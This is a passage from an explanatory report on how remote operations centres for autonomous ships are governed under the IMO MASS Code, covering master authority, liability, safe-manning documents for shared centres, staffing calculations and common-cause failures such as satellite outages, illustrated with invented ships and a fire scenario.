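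- Dahl can move an operator once a qualified replacement has accepted the ship.
- If the master objects on safety grounds, the move waits until the ship is in a safe condition.
- Dahl can move the operator sooner only if another ship is in more immediate danger, and must tell the master before doing so.
- The log records the objection, the reason for the move and the time.

The third rule is the hardest to accept because the *Birch*'s master remains responsible for a ship that has just lost its operator. Dahl should therefore let the master put the ship into a fallback state first if there is time.

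Hansen also needs protection. On a conventional ship, obeying the master is part of the job. According to Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska, IMO delegates agreed that a master working ashore should not count as a seafarer in that role, and local employment law would apply to remote operators. If Hansen works for a ROM company, Dahl represents the employer and the master may be only a customer's employee. The company could then discipline Hansen for staying with the *Birch* as its master ordered. Its employment terms should therefore require operators to follow a master's safety orders and protect them when they do.

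### The crew see a danger that the sensors miss

The *Cedar* is under remote control at ten knots when a deckhand sees a dark, unlit wooden boat about 600 metres ahead. Neither the radar nor the cameras show it. Hansen doubts the report and does not want to turn, because there is shallow water on one side and a ferry on the other.

At ten knots, the *Cedar* covers about 310 metres a minute and will reach the boat in just under two minutes. If the deckhand takes 30 seconds to contact the centre and Hansen spends a minute checking the radar, less than half a minute remains. By then the ship may be unable to stop or turn in time, so the company needs to decide beforehand whose judgement prevails.

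The Code is clear once the master is awake and on the bridge. The master is on board because the crew are (II/14.2.1.12), is responsible for the ship and should be able to intervene. If the master orders a turn, Hansen should make it or let the bridge take control, and they can discuss any disagreement afterwards. The override should work from any place where people can control navigation (III/16.5), but this helps only if the *Cedar*'s bridge is one of those places.

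Authority is hardest to settle before the master arrives. The Code gives powers of oversight and override to onboard crew responsible for managing the ship's operations (II/8.7.1), a group that may not include a deckhand, so the company has to decide what the deckhand can do. A good rule would let anyone on board order the centre to slow the ship, but leave changes of course to qualified people. Slowing down for a boat that turns out to be a shadow wastes a few minutes. Hansen should be able to refuse the order only by naming a specific danger, such as a ship close behind.

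There are good reasons to trust the crew's senses. Jung and colleagues note that people on board can assess the situation themselves without relying on remote sensors. Some technicians also told them that a change in an engine's sound can be the first sign of trouble. Their model still treats the crew as a backup and makes the centre responsible until the crew take over. If followed strictly, the model would let Hansen hold the course while the deckhand was still trying to convince the centre.

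Operators will sometimes be right and the crew wrong. In fog, Hansen's radar may show a ship that nobody on the *Cedar*'s deck can see. The same rule can apply whether the crew or an operator reports the danger. The first response is cautious, and the master then decides what to do next. Emergency drills should include both onboard crew and remote operators (II/14.4.1.1). Companies should include such a disagreement in the drills, since a deckhand who has never spoken to Hansen may hesitate to give an order.

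### Who is to blame when the master could not act?

Suppose Dahl moves Hansen too early, and the *Birch* hits a fishing boat before Vik understands the traffic. The master is responsible for the ship, Vik has the controls, the ROM company employs both Vik and Dahl, and the shipowner hired the ROM company.

The Code does not determine who must pay or who has committed an offence. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz distinguishes the master's operational responsibility from the accountability of those who design, deploy or operate software, and separates both from legal liability. In this view, the main danger is a "capability gap", in which a master is formally responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means to act.

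The *Birch*'s master fits this description well. The master had objected to the move and could not make Vik understand the situation any faster. A court could reasonably consider the same facts when deciding whether the master was negligent, although Leite Neves da Luz does not offer the capability gap as a new test of liability. The master's position would be weaker if the master had had time to stop the *Birch* but had chosen to sail on.

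*IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, notes that existing liability treaties assume a master and crew are working on board. Companies may therefore try to settle the open questions in their contracts. A contract can divide the cost between the shipowner and the ROM company, but the injured fishermen never signed it and can claim against anyone the law makes liable. For a collision like this one, Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Act now, not later* lists the owner, the centre's operator, the software developer and the flag State as parties that may be liable.

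#### A cap on what a ROM company pays

A ROM company will also want to know whether it can limit what it pays. The Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims allows a ship's owner or "operator" to cap its total liability for many kinds of accident. Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska warn against assuming that this covers a remote operator just because the words are similar.

A 2021 English case concerned the *Stema Barge II*, an unmanned barge carrying rock, which dragged its anchor in a storm and damaged an undersea power cable between England and France. A company, Stema UK, had put two employees on the barge to drop the anchor and do other work, supervised by a third ashore. The first judge held that this made Stema UK an operator with the right to limit its liability. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because working a ship's machinery was not enough without a wider role in managing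 or controlling the ship. The court saw no reason to treat unmanned ships differently.

A ROM company that only steers the *Birch* may therefore be unable to use this cap. An Australian court took a similar view of companies that only supply a crew, and gave more weight to who controlled the choice and qualifications of the master and crew. A ROM company that also appoints the masters would have a stronger claim to the cap, so a company with less authority over the ship could owe more.

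The convention also protects people for whose acts the shipowner is responsible. A ROM company could qualify this way if national law makes the owner answerable for such a contractor. Until courts decide, ROM companies will probably ask shipowners to cover any liability above the cap.

Whether a company benefits from being an operator depends on the treaty. The treaty on pollution from ships' fuel includes the operator in its definition of shipowner, so the operator can be liable for a spill, but the treaty on oil pollution from tankers protects the operator from direct claims. The same ROM company might therefore argue that it is an operator after one accident and deny it after another.

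Cargo claims raise a similar problem. The Hague-Visby Rules, which govern many contracts for carrying goods, can excuse a carrier for navigation errors by the master, the crew or the carrier's servants. If Vik works for an independent ROM company, the cargo owner could argue that Vik is none of these, so the defence does not apply. AUTOSHIPMAN's wide definition of crew may help the carrier, but the cargo owner is not a party to that contract either.

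#### Evidence of who decided

The Code is voluntary, but Leite Neves da Luz expects that practice under it may influence what governments and the industry consider reasonable. A company that never documented its lines of authority could then find it harder to defend itself, even in a country where the Code is not binding.

The *Birch*'s master would also need proof of the objection. A log of steering commands would show that control moved from Hansen to Vik, but not Dahl's order or the master's protest. Ships' voyage data recorders already record conversation on the bridge, and a shared centre should also record conversations between masters, operators and the supervisor. The Code requires companies to keep logged data for only 30 days (II/9.10.2), but the centre should keep these recordings for much longer after any accident or disputed order.

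## What must the safe-manning papers say when ships share a centre?

The number of navigators on duty is set long before two masters need the same one. On a conventional ship, the owner cannot decide this number alone, because the flag State issues a minimum safe manning document (MSMD) and the ship may not sail with fewer people than the document lists. The MASS Code extends this document to remote operations centres and adds a joint plan for any centre that operates several ships.

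### How a flag State sets the crew of a conventional ship

SOLAS requires a safe-manning document, and IMO's *Principles of Minimum Safe Manning*, a resolution from 2011, describes how to decide the crew. The company divides the ship's work into functions, such as navigation and engineering, and then into tasks. For each task it estimates the working hours, the frequency, the skills needed and the consequences of doing it badly. Finally, it works out how many tasks one person can do without losing the required rest, and proposes a crew.

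The Administration should approve the proposal only if fully satisfied with it. The crew should be large enough for peak workload, and the company should explain how the crew would deal with an emergency. On all but small ships, there should be enough deck officers that the master does not have to keep a regular watch. Administrations should think very carefully before accepting fewer than three watch officers. If a change in the trading area, machinery or management affects manning, the company should submit a new proposal.

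No mathematical formula turns these guidelines into a crew size, as Lloyd and Squire point out in the Nautical Institute's *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning*. They give mooring safely in bad weather as an example of peak workload. The Luxembourg Maritime Administration's *Minimum Safe Manning Document* suggests using formal risk assessment, and expects the minimum crew to cope with accidents and pollution as well as routine work. Much still depends on judgement, so two flag States can reasonably approve different crews for similar ships.

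The finished document is a short table listing each grade, the certificate it requires and the number of people, with space below for special conditions. An inspector can check compliance by going on board and counting the crew, and IMO urges port States to accept compliance as evidence that a visiting ship is safely manned.

The 2011 principles already list the company's shore support among the factors that affect crew size. However, they are based on the assumption that the people in the table are on the ship.

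### Two documents for each ship and one plan for the centre

A ship under the MASS Code still has its own MSMD (II/5.9.2), even if nobody normally sails on it. The centre also has a separate MSMD for each ship it operates (II/5.9.3). It should also have a MASS ROC Master Plan (MRMP), which covers watchkeeping and other tasks. Each Administration that has issued an MSMD covered by the plan should approve the plan (II/5.9.4).

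The MRMP is the only manning paper that covers all the ships together, but IMO gives it only one sentence. The Code does not define the plan, list its contents or provide a model form. A 2026 summary of the Code by the insurer Steamship Mutual mentions the MSMD but not the MRMP.

The Code is more specific about the MSMDs, which should define everyone's role (II/14.2.1.4) and whether onboard crew, remote operators or both fill each capacity (II/14.2.1.5). The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* also highlights this second point. The minimum manning level should take account of fatigue and allow enough rest for people ashore as well as on board. The MSMD should also address each mode of operation, according to a note in the model record for the ship's safety certificate.

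Between them, the *Alder*'s two documents might therefore contain something like this invented table:

| Capacity | Sailing autonomously in open water | Steered from shore near a port | Repair team on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | Ashore | Ashore | On board |
| Navigator | Ashore, may also watch other ships | Ashore, this ship only | Ashore, this ship only |
| Engineer | Ashore, may also watch other ships | Ashore, may also watch other ships | On board |

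A document with only one line for the navigator would not show the change between the first two columns, and that change matters most to a shared centre.

Some of the work in the 2011 principles, such as cooking and medical care, is unnecessary when nobody is on board. Someone must still fight fires and control flooding, but an operator ashore can do this only if the ship has equipment that works without a crew. Remote operators need STCW-level qualifications (II/14.2.2.1), but these do not help with a job that must be done by hand on the ship, so the Administration can require somebody to do it on board (II/14.2.2.2).

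In 2025 Germany and its co-sponsors went further, with a draft under which a remote operator would not validate the safety of a task that the Administration wants done on board. The adopted chapter has no separate provision on this, so a flag State that does not want an operator approving a mooring inspection from a camera picture should write that restriction into the MSMD.

#### One navigator or five?

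The number of people is harder to state ashore than at sea. A ship's document counts everyone on board, including those asleep, but staff ashore go home between shifts. If they work 35 hours a week, a centre needs 4.8 navigators to keep one at a desk for all 168 hours of the week. One flag State might therefore write "1" for the *Alder* and another might write "5" for the *Birch*, when both could mean one navigator on duty at all times.

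The model form has a single column for numbers, and its wording refers to people a ship "carries" when it "proceeds to sea". An MSMD for a centre should give two figures: the number of positions on watch and the number of people employed to fill them. II/14.2.2.3 supports including the second figure, since it calls for enough qualified operators to cover all the watches.

### How the papers fit together

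A company cannot sensibly write the MRMP first, because each paper relies on others:

| Paper | What it should establish | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Task allocation summary | What people and machines do in normal, abnormal and emergency situations | Both MSMDs |
| Concept of operations (ConOps) | How the ship operates, who is involved and where | Risk assessment and approval |
| Ship's MSMD | Who must be on board in each mode | The centre's MSMD, which covers the work left ashore |
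| Centre's MSMD for that ship | Who must be ashore in each mode | The MRMP |
| MRMP | How the centre's staff cover all the ships | The duty roster |
| ROC certificate and record for that ship | That the centre can operate the ship, and within what limits | The MRMP, which must stay within those limits |
| Staffing records | Who actually worked | Inspections and investigations |

The Code's framework for a concept of operations (ConOps) includes a section on minimum manning, so the company has to propose a figure there before the Administration settles it in the minimum safe manning document (MSMD). If the Administration then asks for another engineer, the company also has to correct the ConOps.

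Each ship's papers can also be correct on their own but conflict with those of other ships. Suppose the centre has four control stations, and the records for five ships each reserve one station for that ship in an emergency. The centre could meet any one of these reservations, but not all five at once. The MRMP should reveal the conflict, provided that somebody adds up the limits in all the records.

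The model ROC record lists "human element" as an example of a limit. A flag State could use that entry to cap the number of other ships the ROC's operators may watch, or to require a named qualification. This would put the limit in a certificate that surveyors check, instead of leaving it in a plan with no standard form.

Staffing records have the same weakness as the station limits. The company should keep records showing that it complies with the MSMDs (II/5.9.5). If five owners each keep their own, all five can correctly list Hansen as on watch from two until six. Only a record organised by person would show that Hansen was watching five ships, or had come straight from another shift. The centre should keep that combined record and give every owner and flag State access to it.

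Germany and its co-sponsors proposed a crew list naming both remote operators and people on board, with copies at the centre and on the ship. The adopted manning chapter does not include this list, but it would be worth adding because a port inspector on the *Alder* can confirm that nobody is on board but cannot count the navigators in another country.

### Five ships and ten navigators

The *Alder* and the *Birch* now share a centre with three more imaginary ships, the *Elm*, the *Fir* and the *Hazel*. All five sail with nobody on board. The *Alder*, *Elm* and *Fir* fly the Norwegian flag, and the *Birch* and *Hazel* fly the Danish flag. Each ship's minimum safe manning document (MSMD) requires one navigator on watch at the centre.

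A position staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If navigators work 35 hours a week, five dedicated positions, one for each ship, need 5 × 168 ÷ 35 = 24 people. If two navigators on watch share the five ships, the centre needs 2 × 168 ÷ 35 = 9.6 people, rounded up to ten. The last column in the table assumes leave, illness and training reduce each person's average to 28 hours a week.

| Navigators on watch | Hours to cover each week | People at 35 hours | People at 28 hours |
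|---|---|---|---|
| Five, one for each ship | 840 | 24 | 30 |
| Three, shared | 504 | 15 | 18 |
| Two, shared | 336 | 10 | 12 |

Sharing two positions reduces the number of people needed from 24 to 10, which is why the wording of the MSMDs matters so much to owners. The calculation shows only how many people it takes to fill the positions. It does not establish that two navigators can safely watch five ships, and neither do experiments with one operator and several ships.

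Even with five dedicated positions, ships share some navigators. Each ship needs 4.8 navigators, so five separate teams would have five people each, or 25 in all. The centre can manage with 24 only if four relief navigators each divide their week between two ships. They never watch both ships at once, so this should not be a problem as long as they know both well.

Working hours affect the number of navigators needed nearly as much as sharing does. STCW's rest rules allow seafarers to work up to 91 hours a week. Two people per ship working twelve-hour shifts every day would each work 84 hours a week. Ten navigators could therefore fill all five dedicated positions, but only two positions if they worked 35 hours a week. II/14.2.1.9 refers to the STCW rules, but those rules suit people who live at their workplace and then have long periods of leave. A flag State comparing two staffing plans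 should first check what hours each one assumes.

### Can one person count towards several MSMDs?

A crew member on a conventional ship cannot count towards another ship's manning at the same time, because nobody can be on board both. The Code implies, but does not state, that a remote operator can count towards several ships.

The MRMP is the best evidence that ships may share an operator. If every MSMD required a separate navigator at all times, the centre could comply by following each document separately, and there would be little reason for every flag State to approve a joint plan. IMO also provides for task stations that show alerts from several ships (II/13.4.2), which would be odd if each operator could watch only one.

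The opposing case is based on the wording of the documents. The centre has an MSMD for the operation of "that MASS" (II/5.9.3), and the minimum should ensure enough people to operate it effectively and respond to emergencies (II/14.2.1.3). A navigator who is busy with the *Alder* is not available to the *Birch*, whatever the roster shows. A joint plan would be useful even without simultaneous sharing, for example to organise relief navigators and holidays.

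Sharing appears to be permissible if every Administration concerned has approved it in the MRMP, but it would be unwise to rely on that inference. The centre's MSMD for the *Alder* could state, under special conditions, that its navigator may watch up to two other ships in open water, but none while steering the *Alder* near a port. An investigator would then know what the flag State had accepted.

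Writing "0.4 navigators" for each of the five ships would give the right total, but the document would be useless because each ship's need changes through the voyage. The *Alder* needs very little of a navigator's time for most of the night, then a navigator's full attention when it enters port.

### Methods for calculating the crew

*Next Generation Maritime Workforce Planning* (Rizvanolli and John, 2025) describes SCEDAS, a crew-planning framework that follows much the same reasoning as the 2011 principles. Each task has a duration and required qualifications, and an algorithm assigns tasks to people in half-hour blocks while respecting their rest hours. Carnival Maritime has used the framework for its cruise ships. Rizvanolli and John are describing their own product, so their account is not independent.

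Researchers applied SCEDAS to a 100-metre container ship on short-sea routes with a crew of 11: four deck officers, four deck ratings, two engineers and a cook. When they moved the navigational watches ashore, the ship still needed nine people on board and the centre needed three officers, for a total of 12. The master and the second officer had much less to do, but somebody still had to supervise manoeuvres and pilot boarding.

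The result is useful evidence that moving a watch ashore does not automatically save staff, but it probably understates the number needed ashore, because Rizvanolli and John kept the ship's watch system and rest hours. Three people covering 168 hours a week must each work an average of 56 hours, every week. On a 35-hour week, the centre would need five people.

A fairer comparison counts leave both at sea and ashore. Suppose each job at sea takes two people, because crew spend half the year on leave, and each position ashore takes six, as in the 28-hour column above. Five ships like the one in the study would have 110 people before the change. Afterwards they would need 90 for the ships and 30 for five dedicated positions ashore, a total of 120. If two shared positions were enough, the total would be 102. On these assumptions, the company saves staff only if flag States let one navigator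 count towards several ships.

Rizvanolli and John also explain why staffing is harder to calculate for a shared centre than for a ship. The centre's ships may have different levels of automation and different service contracts, and the workload rises sharply if two arrive in port together. People on board can take on unexpected jobs at no extra cost, whereas a centre has to schedule its staff in advance. Rizvanolli and John recommend a minimum safe manning standard for centres, based on a defined list of services and an analysis of the tasks.

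Kooij and Hekkenberg developed another task-based method for finding the cheapest order in which to automate a ship's work. According to Rizvanolli and John, it does not schedule the people ashore, so it would be of limited help with an MRMP.

SCEDAS could give flag States a common set of assumptions to discuss, but the published calculation covers one ship. It does not test whether a person can switch between the tasks of several ships as easily as the schedule suggests. A centre should compare the calculated workload with the work its operators actually do before using it to justify a smaller staff.

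Official guidance still lags behind the Code. The Barbados Maritime Ship Registry's *Bulletin 011* (2026), on minimum safe manning, cites the 2011 principles and dates from January, four months before IMO adopted the Code. IMO plans to develop guidance on training, certification and watchkeeping during the experience-building phase, and mandatory standards later. Companies that want to share operators now will probably have to agree on the details with each flag State.

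### When another ship joins

Suppose the *Cedar* joins the five ships under the Dutch flag. The company hires no one, so two navigators now watch six ships. The five existing MSMDs still require one navigator each, and those requirements appear to be met just as well as before.

II/6.4.2 should prevent this change from going unnoticed, because adding a second ship may reopen a centre's approval, and the same reasoning applies to adding a sixth. If the change alters the ConOps, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

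The weak point is the link to the ConOps. If the *Alder*'s ConOps states that its navigator watches at most two other ships, adding the *Cedar* may change the ConOps. If the ConOps describes the centre without mentioning other ships, the company could argue that nothing about the *Alder* has changed. That argument should fail, because operational changes at the centre are a reason to re-evaluate the ConOps (II/8.2.5), but it would be easier to prevent the argument by stating the number of ships in the ConOps from the start.

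The survey rules are less helpful. Their examples of changes that should lead to an additional survey of a ship include adding a centre to the list approved for it (II/5.2.2.4), but their examples for a centre do not include adding a ship (II/5.4.2.4). The examples are not exhaustive, so flag States can still ask for a survey of the centre, and they should do so when ships share it.

The company would then send each flag State an updated risk assessment and task allocation summary, and all three States would need to approve the new MRMP. To avoid repeating this for every ship, the company could ask the States to approve a range in advance. For example, the plan might allow up to six ships if no more than two are near a port at once, and require a third navigator beyond that. The *Cedar* would still need its own certificates and MSMDs.

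A ship can also join on provisional certificates while its tests continue (II/5.5). The same navigators would then be testing one ship while watching five others in normal service. Tests create extra work at unpredictable times, so requiring a dedicated navigator for the new ship would be sensible.

### When the flag States disagree

Before the *Cedar* joins, Norway accepts one navigator for its three ships, but Denmark wants each of its two ships to have a navigator who watches no other ship. The centre now needs three navigators on watch and 15 people instead of ten.

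Suppose Denmark instead accepts a navigator who watches no more than two ships. The two Danish ships can share one navigator and the three Norwegian ships another, so ten people are again enough. But if the navigator for the Norwegian ships has to concentrate on the *Alder*, the other navigator cannot take the *Elm* without breaking the Danish limit. The plan complies with both governments' rules only as long as neither navigator needs the other's help.

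Each government can block the joint plan by refusing to approve it. The Code provides no lead Administration, deadline or procedure for settling a disagreement, and no rule that one government should accept another's assessment. The company might instead write two plans, one for each flag. The wording of II/5.9.4 does not clearly exclude this, but it would defeat the purpose, because each plan could list the same reserve navigator and neither government would know that the other was relying on that person too.

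It would be better if one flag State led the assessment and the others kept their right to refuse. All the flag States should at least use the same definition of "one navigator" and see the same combined roster.

Flag states may also differ on whether to treat the centre as an extension of the bridge under STCW's watchkeeping rules. At MSC 111, IMO recorded one delegation's view that there was too little experience to decide this, but the working group kept the option. If Norway used it and Denmark declined, one navigator would be under two sets of rules during the same watch. The MRMP should apply the stricter rule to everyone.

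#### A centre in a third country

If the centre is in Poland, the Norwegian and Danish governments still issue its certificates and MSMDs. Poland has no role under the Code in approving the MRMP, although Polish employment law may determine how long the navigators can work. According to Germany's paper, MSC 109 agreed that labour and social matters for remote operators belong to the International Labour Organization, so IMO's manning rules are unlikely to settle the question of working hours.

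If the company had planned for 40 hours a week, two shared positions would take nine people. If the local limit then turned out to be 35, the centre would be one person short and in breach of a plan that both flag States had approved. The company should therefore show both States the local limit when applying for approval, and tell them if the limit changes.

Certificates may also be an obstacle. Under STCW, an officer with a foreign certificate normally needs the flag State's endorsement to serve on its ships. If Norway and Denmark both apply this rule to operators ashore, a navigator with a Polish certificate who watches all five ships needs two endorsements. Someone with only one cannot act as a reserve for the whole centre, even if the roster shows a full team.

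#### A ship changes flag

The owner of the *Hazel* sells the ship, and it moves from the Danish to the Dutch flag. Its safety certificate and ROC certificate cease to be valid on transfer (II/5.6.1.3). The Netherlands should issue new ones only when it is fully satisfied with the ship. It would also need to issue new MSMDs and would become the third government to approve the MRMP.

The Code does not make clear whether the old plan remains valid for the other four ships. If it lapses, the sale of one ship removes the basis for sharing navigators among the rest. The centre would then need 20 people to fill four dedicated positions, and it has ten. If the plan stays in force unchanged, it still describes a fleet of five ships, although one has been sold.

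The plan should treat leaving and joining differently. It could let a ship leave without fresh approval, provided that no staff or equipment leave with it, because the remaining four ships would share the same two navigators and compete less for their time. The *Hazel* could return once all three governments had approved the plan.

A lapsed ROC certificate raises a similar problem, because each Administration reviews only the certificates it issued. The words "by that Administration" were still in square brackets in the February 2026 draft that Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS reviewed. The adopted text keeps the words, so the MRMP is the natural place for a commitment to tell every flag State when any of the centre's certificates lapses.

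### A plan that works only on quiet nights

Manning should account for normal operation (including degraded states), fallback states and emergencies (II/5.9.6). This is fairly simple for a single ship. The centre's MSMD for the *Alder* might call for one shared navigator in normal operation and one dedicated navigator in an emergency.

All five MSMDs could contain the same two lines, and the centre could satisfy any one of them at any time. With two navigators on watch, an emergency on the *Alder* leaves one navigator for the other four ships, which may already exceed a limit of two or three ships per person. A second emergency leaves the remaining three ships unwatched.

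The flag States should therefore ask to see the roster for a bad hour as well as an average night. The company would have to show who takes over the remaining ships, how many that person may watch and how soon more help arrives. A navigator on call at home half an hour away can help with a long engine failure but not with a possible collision ten minutes away. Keeping a third navigator at the centre all week would bring the total to 15 people, nine fewer than five dedicated positions would need.

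Some peaks are predictable, so the company can plan around them. If the *Alder* and the *Birch* are both due in port at six, one can slow down during the night and arrive at eight. The MRMP could limit how many ships may be near a port at once, just as a ship's operational envelope may limit the traffic around it. If the company was short of navigators, it would then have to delay a ship, which an owner under commercial pressure might otherwise resist.

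Poor data links are harder to schedule around. Germany and its co-sponsors wanted manning levels to take account of connectivity and how it might degrade. The adopted manning chapter does not mention connectivity, which the Code treats mainly as a technical matter. But a navigator who has to wait for pictures or repeat commands spends longer on each ship. If the link to one ship is poor, the plan should allow that navigator fewer ships until the link recovers.

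## What happens when several ships need help at once, or the centre fails?

A poor data link to one ship takes up more of one navigator's time, but a failed link can cut a centre off from its whole fleet. In August 2025, a worldwide fault in the Starlink satellite network halted a US Navy test and left two dozen uncrewed boats floating off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). An outage of that length would be far more dangerous for loaded cargo ships in a strait.

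### Why ships that share a centre fail together

Ships with nothing else in common may share a satellite network, a software supplier, a stretch of sea and a control room. A backup centre solves only some of the resulting problems:

| Shared cause | What the operators lose | Would a second centre help? |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Time, because every ship needs more attention | Yes, if it has spare people |
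| Satellite outage | Contact with every ship on that network | Only if it and the ships can use another network |
| Faulty software update | The same function on every ship or station that received it | Not if the fault is on the ships |
| Cyberattack on the centre | Trust in the screens and commands | Yes, unless the attacker is in both centres |
| Fire or power cut at the centre | The room itself | Yes |

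Adding ships can also weaken the link they share. In Navy tests in April 2025, the Starlink connection was unreliable because controlling several boats and flying drones used so much data. A Navy safety report attributed the trouble to "multiple-vehicle load", along with problems in other suppliers' radios and network equipment. A link that works in a trial with one ship may therefore be inadequate for five.

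Shared causes also make the earlier estimate of how often ships need attention at the same time unreliable, because it treated each ship's needs as independent. Suppose two operators are responsible for five ships, each needing an operator 5% of the time. If those needs are independent, three or more ships need help at once for about 12 minutes a week.

Now suppose that a fifth of each ship's need comes from storms and outages that affect all five ships together. Each ship still needs attention 5% of the time, but all five need it at once for 1% of the week, or 101 minutes. Chance overlaps between the ships' separate problems add another six minutes. The centre is therefore short of operators for 107 minutes a week, about nine times as long as before. A company that looked only at average workload would miss this increase, because the average is unchanged.

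The one-fifth share is an assumption, but even if only a fiftieth of the need were shared, the shortage would nearly double, to 21 minutes. Those extra minutes are also the worst, because every ship needs help and nobody has a quiet ship to put aside.

### When San Francisco's robotaxis all asked for help

Waymo runs driverless taxis that can ask remote staff for advice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

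Waymo (2026) told its state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems for the first five hours. At around 3 pm, Waymo started recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power too. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, replies slowed and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

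Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help for at least two minutes. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figure. SFCTA also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

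City staff trying to report the problem also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the news site The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to tell the city's supervisors how many vehicles it has per assistant, so outsiders cannot work out how many more assistants it needed.

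Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. A shipping company could make the same mistake by requiring an operator to approve every manoeuvre around traffic. An operator can easily handle two requests an hour from one ship, but in fog five ships might send requests every few minutes. Porathe's proposed alarm screen avoids this problem because the ship turns by itself if nobody answers.

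Waiting for remote help is riskier for ships than for robotaxis in some ways and safer in others. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) explains that Waymo's remote staff do not take control of the car. A ship's operator may have to steer, which takes longer than answering a question. A stopped ship also drifts unless it anchors or holds position under power, and moving it may take a tug, whereas a stopped car stays where it is and a firefighter can drive it away. But a centre with five ships will never face hundreds of requests, and a ship in open water usually has longer before it hits anything. The blackout is good evidence of how a queue forms, but not of how long ships could safely wait in one.

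### What the Code provides

Under II/13.4.4, abnormal situations and conditions concerning more than one ship should count as alarms. A slight delay in one ship's data might merit only a caution, but the same delay on all five would be an alarm. The rule makes sense because a small shared symptom may be the first sign of a large failure. Waymo has since added a similar internal alert for a sudden increase in requests about dark traffic lights.

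The rule needs some restraint, because read literally it would raise an alarm whenever a breeze slightly exceeded the forecast for two ships, and operators who hear too many such alarms will stop responding. The centre's software also has to compare the ships, since the systems on the *Alder* have no information about the *Birch*. One alarm naming all the affected ships would fit the principle of one alert per situation better than five separate alarms.

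II/13.4.4 classes loss of contact with the whole fleet as an alarm, one rank below an emergency alarm. The loss therefore does not automatically bring in the master and the other dedicated operators who can take control under II/13.4.3. A company should decide in advance when a shared alarm becomes an emergency. It should also decide how many emergencies its dedicated operators can handle, because IMO gives no number.

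If the centre fails, neither the failure nor the recovery should put a ship in an unsafe state or create an intolerable risk around it (III/18.2.2). The provision is right to include recovery, because when the power comes back, five ships reconnect, many stored alerts arrive, and a control station might resend an order that made sense twenty minutes earlier. The ships should therefore reject any command issued before the failure.

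Until contact returns, each ship depends on its fallback states and must enter one automatically, because no operator can reach it. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available during normal operations (II/8.4.4), and its machinery should tolerate a lost connection (III/24.2.5).

The designers of these safeguards should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once (II/7.9), but that provision concerns the systems of one ship. The risk assessments for five ships could each be sound by themselves and still all rely on the same tug, anchorage and reserve operator.

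#### A centre that ships should no longer obey

After a cyberattack, a working link may be worse than none, because the intruder can use it to steer the ship. II/12.4.3 therefore calls for early detection and a separate mechanism for shutting off the centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state or is controlled from elsewhere, possibly from on board. It should reconnect only after somebody has confirmed that the centre is secure.

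These procedures belong in each ship's security plan, so a centre shared by five ships has five plans to follow during a single break-in. If the *Alder*'s plan requires isolation at the first suspicion and the *Birch*'s requires proof of a break-in first, an attacker could keep access to the *Birch* while staff are disconnecting the *Alder*. The owners should agree on one threshold for isolation and one person who can make that decision at any hour.

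The threshold for isolating the centre is hard to set because a false alarm also does harm. Isolation sends every ship into a fallback state at once, which creates the emergency everyone wanted to avoid. Checking a hacked computer system may also take days, far longer than a ship can sensibly hold position in a waiting area. The decision to isolate is much easier if another centre is ready to take the ships.

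### Two operators, five ships and a fire

Suppose the centre is running the five ships from the manning example, with nobody on board any of them. Hansen and Vik are on watch, Dahl is supervising, and the five masters are asleep in the building. The main link runs through a cable from the centre, and a spare link uses another network. IMO gives no response times in minutes, so the times here are invented.

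The *Fir* is in open water, three miles upwind of a shoal. The *Alder* is two miles from the end of a narrow channel. The *Birch* and the *Elm* are in open water, and the *Hazel* is at anchor.

| Time | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A heat detector goes off in the *Fir*'s engine room | Hansen takes the *Fir*, Vik takes the other four, and Dahl wakes the *Fir*'s master |
| 02:01 | A camera shows smoke | Hansen stops the engine, the fuel supply and the ventilation |
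| 02:02 | The main link fails and all five ships switch to the spare | Dahl reserves most of its capacity for the *Fir*, calls the second centre and wakes the other masters |
| 02:03 | The *Birch* anchors, the *Elm* holds position, the *Hazel* stays at anchor, and the *Alder* continues at six knots towards a waiting area | Vik concentrates on the *Alder* |
| 02:05 | The *Fir*'s master reaches the desk and orders the release of extinguishing gas | Hansen releases it and watches the temperature in the spaces next to the engine room |
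| 02:07 | The *Fir* is drifting | Dahl orders a tug and warns the coastal authorities |
| 02:10 | Two operators sit down at the second centre | The masters of the *Birch* and the *Elm* brief them |
| 02:20 | The second centre takes control of the *Birch* and the *Elm* | Vik still has the *Alder* and the *Hazel* |
| 02:23 | The *Alder* reaches the waiting area and stops | Vik checks that it is holding position |
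| 02:25 | The second centre takes the *Hazel* | Vik prepares to hand over the *Alder* |
| 02:35 | The second centre takes the *Alder* | Vik is free to help Hansen |

Hansen keeps handling the fire because explaining it to someone else would waste time while it spreads. Hansen and the *Fir*'s master are the dedicated operators that II/13.4.3 refers to. The rest of the plan has to keep them from being interrupted, so the calls go through Dahl.

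Vik briefly has four ships, possibly more than the centre's manning plan allows. That is tolerable only because three of them have stopped. The second centre takes over those three first, because its operators can get to know a stationary ship without much danger. It takes over the *Alder* only after the ship has left the channel.

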